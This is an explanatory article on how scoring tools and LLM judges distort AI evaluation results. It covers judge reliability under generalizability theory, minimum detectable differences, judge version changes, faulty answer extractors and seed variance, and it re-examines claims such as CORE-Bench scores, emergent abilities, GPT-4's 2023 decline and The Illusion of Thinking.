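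Human readers also raise false alarms. If one reply in 200 is deceptive, a reader who wrongly marks one honest reply in 200 as deceptive would roughly double the measured rate in a random sample. A second person should therefore check every reply the first marks as deceptive.

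## The smallest difference a judge can detect

Many evaluators have no human labels and compare models only by a judge's average ratings. If one model averages 7.4 and another 7.2, the gap is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than the gaps that usually appear between two equally good models scored the same way. The smallest gap that passes this test is the minimum detectable difference. With a single judge, it can stay large no matter how many questions the models answer.

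### Where the variance comes from

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, splits the variance in scores among its sources. Suppose two judges rate models A and B from 0 to 5, and each figure below is an average over thousands of questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Judge 2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Judge 2 scores 0.6 points lower than judge 1 on average. This offset is shared by both models, so it cancels when the same judge scores both. But judge 1 scores A 0.4 points above B, while judge 2 scores B 0.2 points above A. This disagreement is the model-by-judge interaction, which is the model-specific offset *b* from the first section.

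*Ask Which, Not How Good* applies the theory to LLM judges. In its equation, the score of model *m* on question *i* from judge *j* in repeat *r* is

$$X_{mijr} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mj} + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{mij} + \nu_{r(mij)}$$

where *μ* is the overall average and each *ν* is the effect of one source or combination of sources. For example, *ν* with the subscript *mi* is large when a model does unusually well on a particular question. If all models answer the same questions and have the same judges, every term without an *m* cancels in a comparison. The rest, apart from the model's own effect, make up the error variance of a model's average score:

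$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

Here *n* counts the questions, judges and repeats, and the last term is noise between repeats. Reliability (*R*) and the minimum detectable difference (MDD) follow from this variance:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2_\delta}$$

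The average scores of two equally good models would differ by more than the MDD only 5% of the time. The formula has a 2 under the root because both averages contain error. A real difference equal to the MDD would still go undetected about half the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.96, which raises the MDD by about 43% and the chance of detecting a difference of that size to 80%.

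### Why more questions stop helping

With one judge, the number of judges is 1. As the number of questions grows, every part of the error variance shrinks toward zero except the model-by-judge term, which isn't divided by the number of questions. Reliability therefore can't exceed

$$R_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mj}}$$

The next table applies the formulas to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, using variances derived from the figures in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Scores run from 0 to 5, and each judge rates each answer once.

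| Judges | Questions | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

A second judge improves the measurement more than an unlimited supply of further questions.

The usual error bars don't reveal this limit because evaluators often compute them by resampling the questions, which leaves out the judge's share of the error. At 30 questions, that method gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points on the benchmarks in the study, where the minimum detectable differences were 0.58 to 1.24. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena data contained the true value less often as the sample grew, while intervals that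 allowed for the choice of judge and prompt kept their 95% coverage.

### Forty-two systems and nine judges

*Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated the variances from 350,000 judgments. Its 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges rated every answer three times on the same 0-to-5 scale. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set that had separated models well in a screening test.

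Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a copy of another judge that ran through a different provider. The other six were current models that an evaluator might choose. The table shows the highest reliability a single judge can reach and how many judges are needed to reach 0.8, a conventional minimum, with 30 questions.

| Question set | Limit, all nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed, from all nine | Judges needed, from the six |
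|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The result looks much worse with all nine judges than with only the six current ones. A single judge doesn't reach 0.8 on any question set when all nine are included, but does on three sets when only the current six are. On MT-Bench, the six-judge estimate falls short by 0.002, far less than its uncertainty (0.68 to 0.87). The figure of 25 judges is also partly due to the small number of questions. With MT-Bench's full 80, about five judges from the wider group would be enough, as the earlier table shows.

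A judge's measured reliability also depends on how much the models differ in quality. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7% and varied only the spread in answer quality. A common reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Including some very weak models in a benchmark likewise makes a judge look more reliable. On MT-Bench, differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance across all 42 systems, but only 2.8% among the top ten. One judge put two neighbors in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The minimum detectable difference is a better figure to publish than a reliability statistic, because its formula doesn't include the variance between models.

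### Published improvements against the threshold

The study also collected 60 improvements from papers that used judges' ratings and converted them to the 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.41 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on the screened questions.

Most of the 60 papers used benchmarks whose thresholds nobody has measured, so the overall comparison is only suggestive. The evidence is better for the 17 improvements claimed on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below that benchmark's threshold of 0.54, which is based on all nine judges. For the six current judges, whose limit is 0.798, the threshold would be about 0.39 if the other variances stayed the same. That is still more than twice the median claimed improvement. Using MT-Bench's own grading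 prompt would probably lower the threshold further.

A gap below the threshold may still be real, but the experiment hasn't shown it. The threshold also assumes that the claim is about how judges in general would rate quality. A developer who wants to know only which model GPT-4 prefers can treat GPT-4's preferences as what is being measured. In the theory, the judge is then fixed instead of random, and the model-by-judge variance counts as signal. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives an example using simulated ratings of learners' English, where treating three judges as fixed raised reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure applies only to claims about those three judges, not to claims about judges in general. A claim that a new training method works is broader still, because it also has to allow for variation between training runs, which a later section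 covers.

### What pairwise comparison gains and costs

Asking which of two answers is better nearly removes the limit. In a smaller experiment, *Ask Which, Not How Good* had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The highest reliability a single judge could reach was 0.986. This figure uses only the 11 systems with complete data, but the low end of its 95% interval, 0.934, is above every limit for ratings from all nine judges. Leaving out the oldest models lowered the limit only to between 0.954 and 0.974.

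Pairwise judges probably agree more than judges that assign scores because they only have to pick the better answer. One judge might take half a point off for a missing caveat and another might take off two, so a model that often omits caveats gets very different ratings from them. Both may still prefer the same answer when comparing it with a weaker one.

Pairwise comparisons are subject to order bias. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its output first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant wouldn't remove it. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, which is smaller than the average advantage of going first. Judging each pair in both orders balances this advantage but doubles the number of calls.

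Small gaps also remain hard to detect in a balanced comparison. With one judge and AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 9.8 points, and 37 of the 53 published improvements were smaller than the threshold for one judge. Reliability was still 0.986 because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and a judge can rank such a varied group almost perfectly without being able to separate two systems at 50% and 55%. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on a very small model-by-judge variance estimated from 11 systems and four judges. Using the variance from only one of the two orders would put the threshold for unlimited questions near 5 points instead of 9.

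### Judges that looked perfectly consistent

The main experiment included repeats to measure how much a judge's rating changes when it sees the same answer again. The researcher sent requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to model providers. The gateway cached replies, so it answered identical requests with the stored reply instead of calling the judge again. As a result, the ratings at first seemed not to change at all, and in 99.8% of the repeated cases the replies were byte-for-byte identical.

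The response identifiers in the logs exposed the fault. Without them, the study would have reported a noise variance of zero and concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent. The mistake would have been hard to notice in the final thresholds, because when every repeat is a copy, the formulas assign the noise to the three-way interaction between model, question and judge, and the error for a single rating comes out about right. But the study would have been wrong about the judges' consistency and about the value of repeating a rating.

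A second fault left one judge with no ratings, though the description of the experiment still included that judge. Some reasoning models returned empty replies because the output limit allowed room for a score but not for the reasoning before it.

Even real consistency between repeats is weak evidence of a good measurement. In Kishore's simulation, agreement among five repeats with the same judge and prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single rating was 0.74 once differences between judges and prompts counted as error. Consistency also depends on the sampling temperature. In the essay-grading audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 rather than zero caused 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge.

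### Replacing the judge

A judge's strictness cancels out of a comparison only if the same judge grades everything being compared. In the main part of that audit, 12 judges graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below, but all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores. On a set of English essays, the judges' average grades spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

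New versions of a judge can be stricter or more lenient. These are the changes on the Brazilian essays:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see grades fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation even if the students wrote equally well. Grading 100 essays by hand and shifting each version's scores to match removed the false decline on average, usually to within 13 points. It did not make individual grades trustworthy. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed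 16%. (All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may explain part of the shifts.)

The audit also tested whether correcting for strictness would change which judge agrees best with people. It found no reversal larger than chance would produce, though it could have detected only large ones. Strictness is a proven problem for pass marks and trends over time, but this test did not show that it affects the choice of judge.

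Zhang and Yang found that a new version of a judge can also rank outputs differently or stop distinguishing between them. They had old and new versions of three open models rate research proposals, then compared the 30% that each version rated highest.

| New version | Change in average rating, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
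| Gemma 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise, because the same version picks a somewhat different set on a second run. Replacing the version added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Gemma's new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. These two large shifts mostly cancelled out in the average, but no single correction can turn the old ratings into the new ones. Mistral's new version gave the same rating to 93% of the proposals. Its written comments still differed between proposals, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so it had failed only at turning its assessments into numbers. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in ratings, and the same version worked normally on code reviews.

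If the new judge's scores have simply shifted, the evaluator can recalibrate. If the new judge ranks outputs in a different order, the evaluator has to either rerate the old outputs with it or keep the old judge. A judge that gives almost everything the same rating is unusable for that task. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples can identify which case applies, although they chose the cutoffs after seeing some of their data.

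A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared neighboring sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four datasets. Only two of 18 upgrades brought a statistically significant gain, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to the next size up. On the adversarial test LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%.

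Judges can also change without anyone deciding to replace them. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, had a Gemini judge label the same answers again a day later. The judge changed 24 of the 75 labels that had marked an answer as endorsing a biased claim, while a Claude judge changed none of the 75. The likely cause of the Gemini judge's changes was the command-line program that sent the requests, which had updated itself overnight and now added about 520 tokens before the prompt.

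A company that monitors a chatbot this way would see its scores move and might blame the chatbot. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks whether the chatbot or the judge changed by using a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge keeps rescoring these answers, and because they never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. In tests with a real change of judge version, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. A common alternative, running a significance test on recent scores every time a new one arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of tests.

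### Confident rankings from erratic verdicts

A stable leaderboard may be based on verdicts that are hard to explain. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* had four judges compare pairs of answers on Arena-Hard Auto. The judges rated each pair on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If a judge follows its instructions, the five ratings should largely predict the verdict. The ratings failed to explain 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

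The benchmark then converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which summarize a model's wins and losses in one number. After this step, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance, and the ranking looked almost free of uncertainty. The study concludes that such rankings can appear certain even when they are largely noise.

The evidence gives good reason to doubt that the ranking measures the five criteria, but it doesn't show that the variance they leave unexplained is random. That variance may also come from qualities that affect the judge's verdicts but aren't in the rubric. Repeated verdicts could distinguish these possibilities, but the analysis doesn't use any. The jump to 99.8% also comes partly from averaging hundreds of verdicts per model, which removes most of the variation between questions, whatever its cause.

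### Questions, judges or a better rubric

A small pilot can show where to spend the budget. The evaluator has a few judges rate the same answers from several models, then compares the rankings. If the rankings change from one batch of questions to the next but the judges agree within each batch, more questions will help. If each judge's ranking is stable but the judges disagree with one another, the evaluator needs more judges. If the models' scores barely differ, the rubric or the questions are the problem.

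The best design usually spreads ratings across both questions and judges. For MT-Bench, *Ask Which, Not How Good* calculates that the best use of 120 ratings per model is 30 questions and four judges, and the best use of 1,080 is 108 questions and ten judges. For every number of ratings the study examined, each judge should rate each answer only once. Similarly, in Kishore's simulation, five repeats raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings from two judges with two prompts each raised it to 0.88. Repeated votes from the same judge tend to share the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes on LLMBar had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes carried little more information than one.

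More judges make a score more reliable but not necessarily more accurate, because generalizability theory treats their shared biases as signal. In a test on news summaries that experts had rated, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the judges were little better than chance at finding the experts' top three systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel's majority vote beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. But an evaluator without human labels wouldn't know which member was best.

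A better rubric can make scores more reliable without adding judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* first rated the MT-Bench answers with a generic rubric, then with the benchmark's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for math, reasoning and coding. On matched data, the limit for a single judge rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Because all three features changed at once, the experiment can't show which helped most. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open research questions in biomedicine, replaced broad ratings with a fixed checklist for each question and raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82.

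Checklists also reduce the differences in strictness that make it hard to substitute one judge for another. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) had three Claude models grade reports known to be correct. On a generic scale from 1 to 5 where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of them, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With a handwritten checklist, every judge passed at least 95.8%. With a model-generated checklist, the judges agreed just as well but wrongly failed almost every report, and none passed more than 4.2%.

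*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. An editing model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which a panel of judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before. Before paying for a larger panel, an evaluator should therefore compare the judges' scores under the rubric with human scores on a sample.

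## Surprising findings that came from the scoring tool

A scoring error does the most harm when someone finds a plausible explanation for the false gap it creates. People then treat the gap as a finding about the model, and other researchers repeat it.

### Six faulty measurements in one study

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Before training, the models reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 Greek questions. Afterwards they did so about 98% of the time. Accuracy hardly moved, and the researchers built five more training sets to try to raise it. They later found six faults in their own measurements, four of which had already led them to write up false conclusions.

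The largest error came from the answer extractor. The prompt asked for the chosen option on the last line, but the code ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the code graded the last option named in the explanation. This penalized wordy models, and the Greek training had made the models much terser. On one test, the trained model appeared 29.8 points better. The advantage disappeared once the code read the requested line first, though the paper gives no exact figure for any remaining difference.

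Another false finding looked like forgetting, a well-known side effect in which new training erases old skills. All 12 trained models scored lower than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. The same scoring tool produced all 12 results, so their agreement did not rule out a shared error. When the researchers asked 300 of the questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

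That gain is about five answers out of 300, which is weak evidence that the models improved. The letter-only format also has problems. On logic questions it pushed the original model down to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. On the full benchmark, the released Qwen model still scores 75.8% on commonsense, compared with 82.4% for the original. Counting only replies that contain the requested line narrows the gap to four points. These figures come from a single training run of a later version, so they don't prove a loss, but the paper's evidence doesn't fully support its statement that "nothing was forgotten."

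Two of the faults were in the questions. Of 450 logic questions, 175 shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and removing them changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. For mathematics, the researchers had translated most of the questions into Greek with a model from the family that wrote their training examples. On questions translated by people, the original model scored 95.6% and a trained model scored 93.6%. On the machine-translated questions, the original model scored 90.7% and the trained model scored 95.3%, probably because the trained model had learned the translator's style of Greek.

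The extractor also read "114.200", the Greek way to write 114,200, as 114.2. Five of six answers in this form lost credit they deserved. The error changed the mathematics score by less than half a point, and the researchers noticed it only when they reread the code to reuse it as a training reward. In that role, the error would have taught the model to avoid Greek number formats. The sixth fault, a hidden setting, is discussed below because of how they traced it.

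### The same training run with a different seed

A more basic check undid most of the remaining accuracy findings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the training examples.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Replies without the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
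| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between single runs that the researchers had been trying to explain. Their usual margin of error, 3.4 points, covered only the choice of test questions. To detect a true difference *Δ* between two training methods 90% of the time, they would need about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

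runs of each method, where *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds. With *σ* at 4.4 points, a 6.3-point difference requires about 11 runs per method and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Three runs give only a rough idea of *σ*, however, and its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The low score from seed 43 may be a poor measure of ability, because part of the "training noise" was a change in how the model answered. The score averages three subjects, and the drop in logic accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two seeds. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one model, changing the seed cut the share of true statements it recognized from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Accuracy on the other two categories was unaffected. The run with seed 43 also left out the requested answer line far more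 often.

One accuracy effect remained. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that also went through a second phase of training on ordinary conversation averaged 66.7 (p = 0.0008). The groups used different mixes of training sets, and the evidence is much weaker after adjusting for that (p = 0.125). Part of the gap arose because the second phase made models skip the answer line more often. The language and length of the reasoning varied much less across seeds than accuracy did.

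### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 51%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then found problems with the test, which the leaderboard team checked. The team's post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, distinguishes two causes of the low score.

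The first was the agent software. The leaderboard had used the same program, CORE-Agent, for every model. Replacing it with Anthropic's Claude Code raised Opus 4.5 to 78% before anyone changed the grading. The leaderboard itself, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the results for other models:

| Model | Best score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
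| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Using the same program for all the models didn't make the comparison fair, because the program shifted each model's score by a different amount. Opus 4.5 scored nine points below Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but 36 points above it with Claude Code. The team doesn't know why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

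The second cause was the grading. The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range predicted from those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected harmless rounding. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on reasonable interpretations. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers on eight such tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%.

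Anthropic confirms the starting and final scores but describes the grading repairs and the new software together, so someone who read only that account might credit the grading repairs with the whole rise. In the order the team made the changes, the software added 36 points and the grading repairs about 18. The split could differ in another order, but nobody regraded the CORE-Agent answers to find out. If regrading could have added passes only on the eight disputed tasks, Opus 4.5 would have scored between 43% and 61% with CORE-Agent under the corrected grading. The software would then account for 34 to 52 points of the rise, and the grading repairs for 1 to 19.

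The final score is still not comparable with the rest of the leaderboard, because the manual corrections apply only to Opus 4.5. The post describes regrading answers that had failed but doesn't mention reviewing those that had passed. With only 45 tasks and one run per entry, smaller gaps such as 51% versus 42% could be due to chance.

The grading faults had gone unnoticed because early agents rarely got far enough to trigger them. The best score was about 20% when the benchmark came out. Stronger agents solved tasks by methods that its creators hadn't expected, and the grader rejected them. (OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found the same problem with tests that demand one particular solution.)

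### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

An older dispute concerns the scoring rule itself. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. When accuracy is plotted against model size, it stays near zero and then rises steeply. If dangerous abilities behave this way, they could appear without warning.

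Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the jumps claimed as emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. One rule gives credit only if the whole output matches the answer exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its chance of getting all *L* tokens right is

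$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

For an answer of ten tokens, steady progress on single tokens produces a sudden rise in exact matches:

| Correct per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

With 100 test questions, the model in the first row would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability altogether.

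To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on arithmetic problems by the number of tokens that would need correcting. With the same outputs, the jump became a smooth curve. They also wrote more test questions, which showed that the small models' exact-match accuracy was low but above chance. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

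Later studies found jumps that this explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams over the course of training, and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Performance still stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that learn addition, using a continuous score based on each answer's worst token. Runs with different random seeds still split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes similar jumps in how models learn facts, which also appear in the loss itself.

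*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. The replies refute the broader idea that every jump is an illusion, but they don't refute the 2023 arithmetic result, because it concerned particular tasks and came from rescoring the same outputs.

A smooth metric isn't always more relevant. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails. For someone who needs the whole number, the rise in whole-number accuracy from 11% to 60% is real, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved gradually.

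### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the most striking result, accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that the model had deteriorated, and the paper spread widely.

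All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always said "no" would have scored zero. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon afterwards, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It also pointed out that the coding test had checked only whether a reply would run as written. The June version put its code between the marks that chatbots use to display a code block, which kept the reply from running.

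Chen and colleagues then revised their paper. The table combines the original prime result with the revised ones.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code passes as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code passes after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |

The code had improved, although the coding test contained only 50 problems. The critique and the revision still seem to disagree about how well the March version distinguishes primes from composites. It does no better than guessing in the critique but scores 84% in the revision, probably because the two tests used different composites. The critique used only products of two primes larger than 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in 5 or an even digit. If the March version still recognized 97.6%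 of the primes, its 84% score implies that it recognized about 70% of the composites, only slightly more than it could have by checking the last digit.

GPT-4 had still changed between March and June, mainly in that it stopped writing out its reasoning when asked. When told to think step by step, it wrote 638 characters on average in March and about four in June, usually just "No". A second task asked how many "happy numbers" a range contained. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt asked for reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. When it didn't, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%.

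Chen and colleagues attribute the changes to a loss of instruction-following, but one of their main measurements of it again counted a small formatting difference as a failure. The measured share of replies that obeyed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, but the June model still used the brackets and had only capitalized the first letter of the answer. An instruction not to apologize or mention being an AI provides better evidence, since GPT-4 obeyed it 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. The extra marks around the code were also a real failure for a company whose software ran the model's replies directly, even though the code inside was better.

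### Puzzles that were too long or had no solution

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on gradually harder puzzles. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room to write more. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A puzzle with *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the models had learned the method but stopped because the answer was too long. In one reproduced output,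 the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.

The table shows how far this could explain the collapse. Its third column is the token limit of 64,000 divided by the number of moves. The last column is for a hypothetical model that gets 99.9% of moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens available per move | Chance of a perfect list |
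|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2,065 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 251 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 16 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 | 0% |

A complete list for 15 disks would not fit, and one for 12 disks would leave little room for reasoning. But the models began to fail at about eight disks, where they had plenty of space. The last column shows that all-or-nothing scoring could also make scores collapse when the error rate is small and constant, by the same formula that makes abilities seem to emerge.

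The two explanations predict different errors. A model that stops early to save space should make only correct moves up to that point, while one that loses track of the puzzle should make an illegal move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. This suggests a real mistake, unless the simulator counted an early stop as a wrong move. The earlier failure with 12 disks also fits poorly with a constant error rate. Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the solution method, and performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. That doesn't rule out a length problem, because the models still had to write the whole list of moves.

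The objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is stronger. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, so the simulator marked models wrong on puzzles that have no solution. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed even with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

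*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they were allowed to solve it in stages, so the length of the answer was only part of the problem. On solvable versions of River Crossing, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These versions need a boat that holds at least four, which allows a simple repeating pattern. The early-2025 models made mistakes in long procedures, but the experiments don't establish a fundamental limit, and the results for the impossible puzzles provide no evidence about reasoning.

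### A reversal that did not come back

Sometimes a check fails to reproduce a surprising result but finds no fault in the scoring tool. A 2026 benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking several together. If this pattern were general, studies of bias could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they asked models to rate or rank applicants.

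In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in a name chosen to suggest race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the published 0.090, and had no significant penalty in rankings.

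They also checked whether their method could have found a disparity. When they planted one of 0.50 standard deviations in the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero. The result is therefore convincing evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones. After they collected more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the published one, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage.

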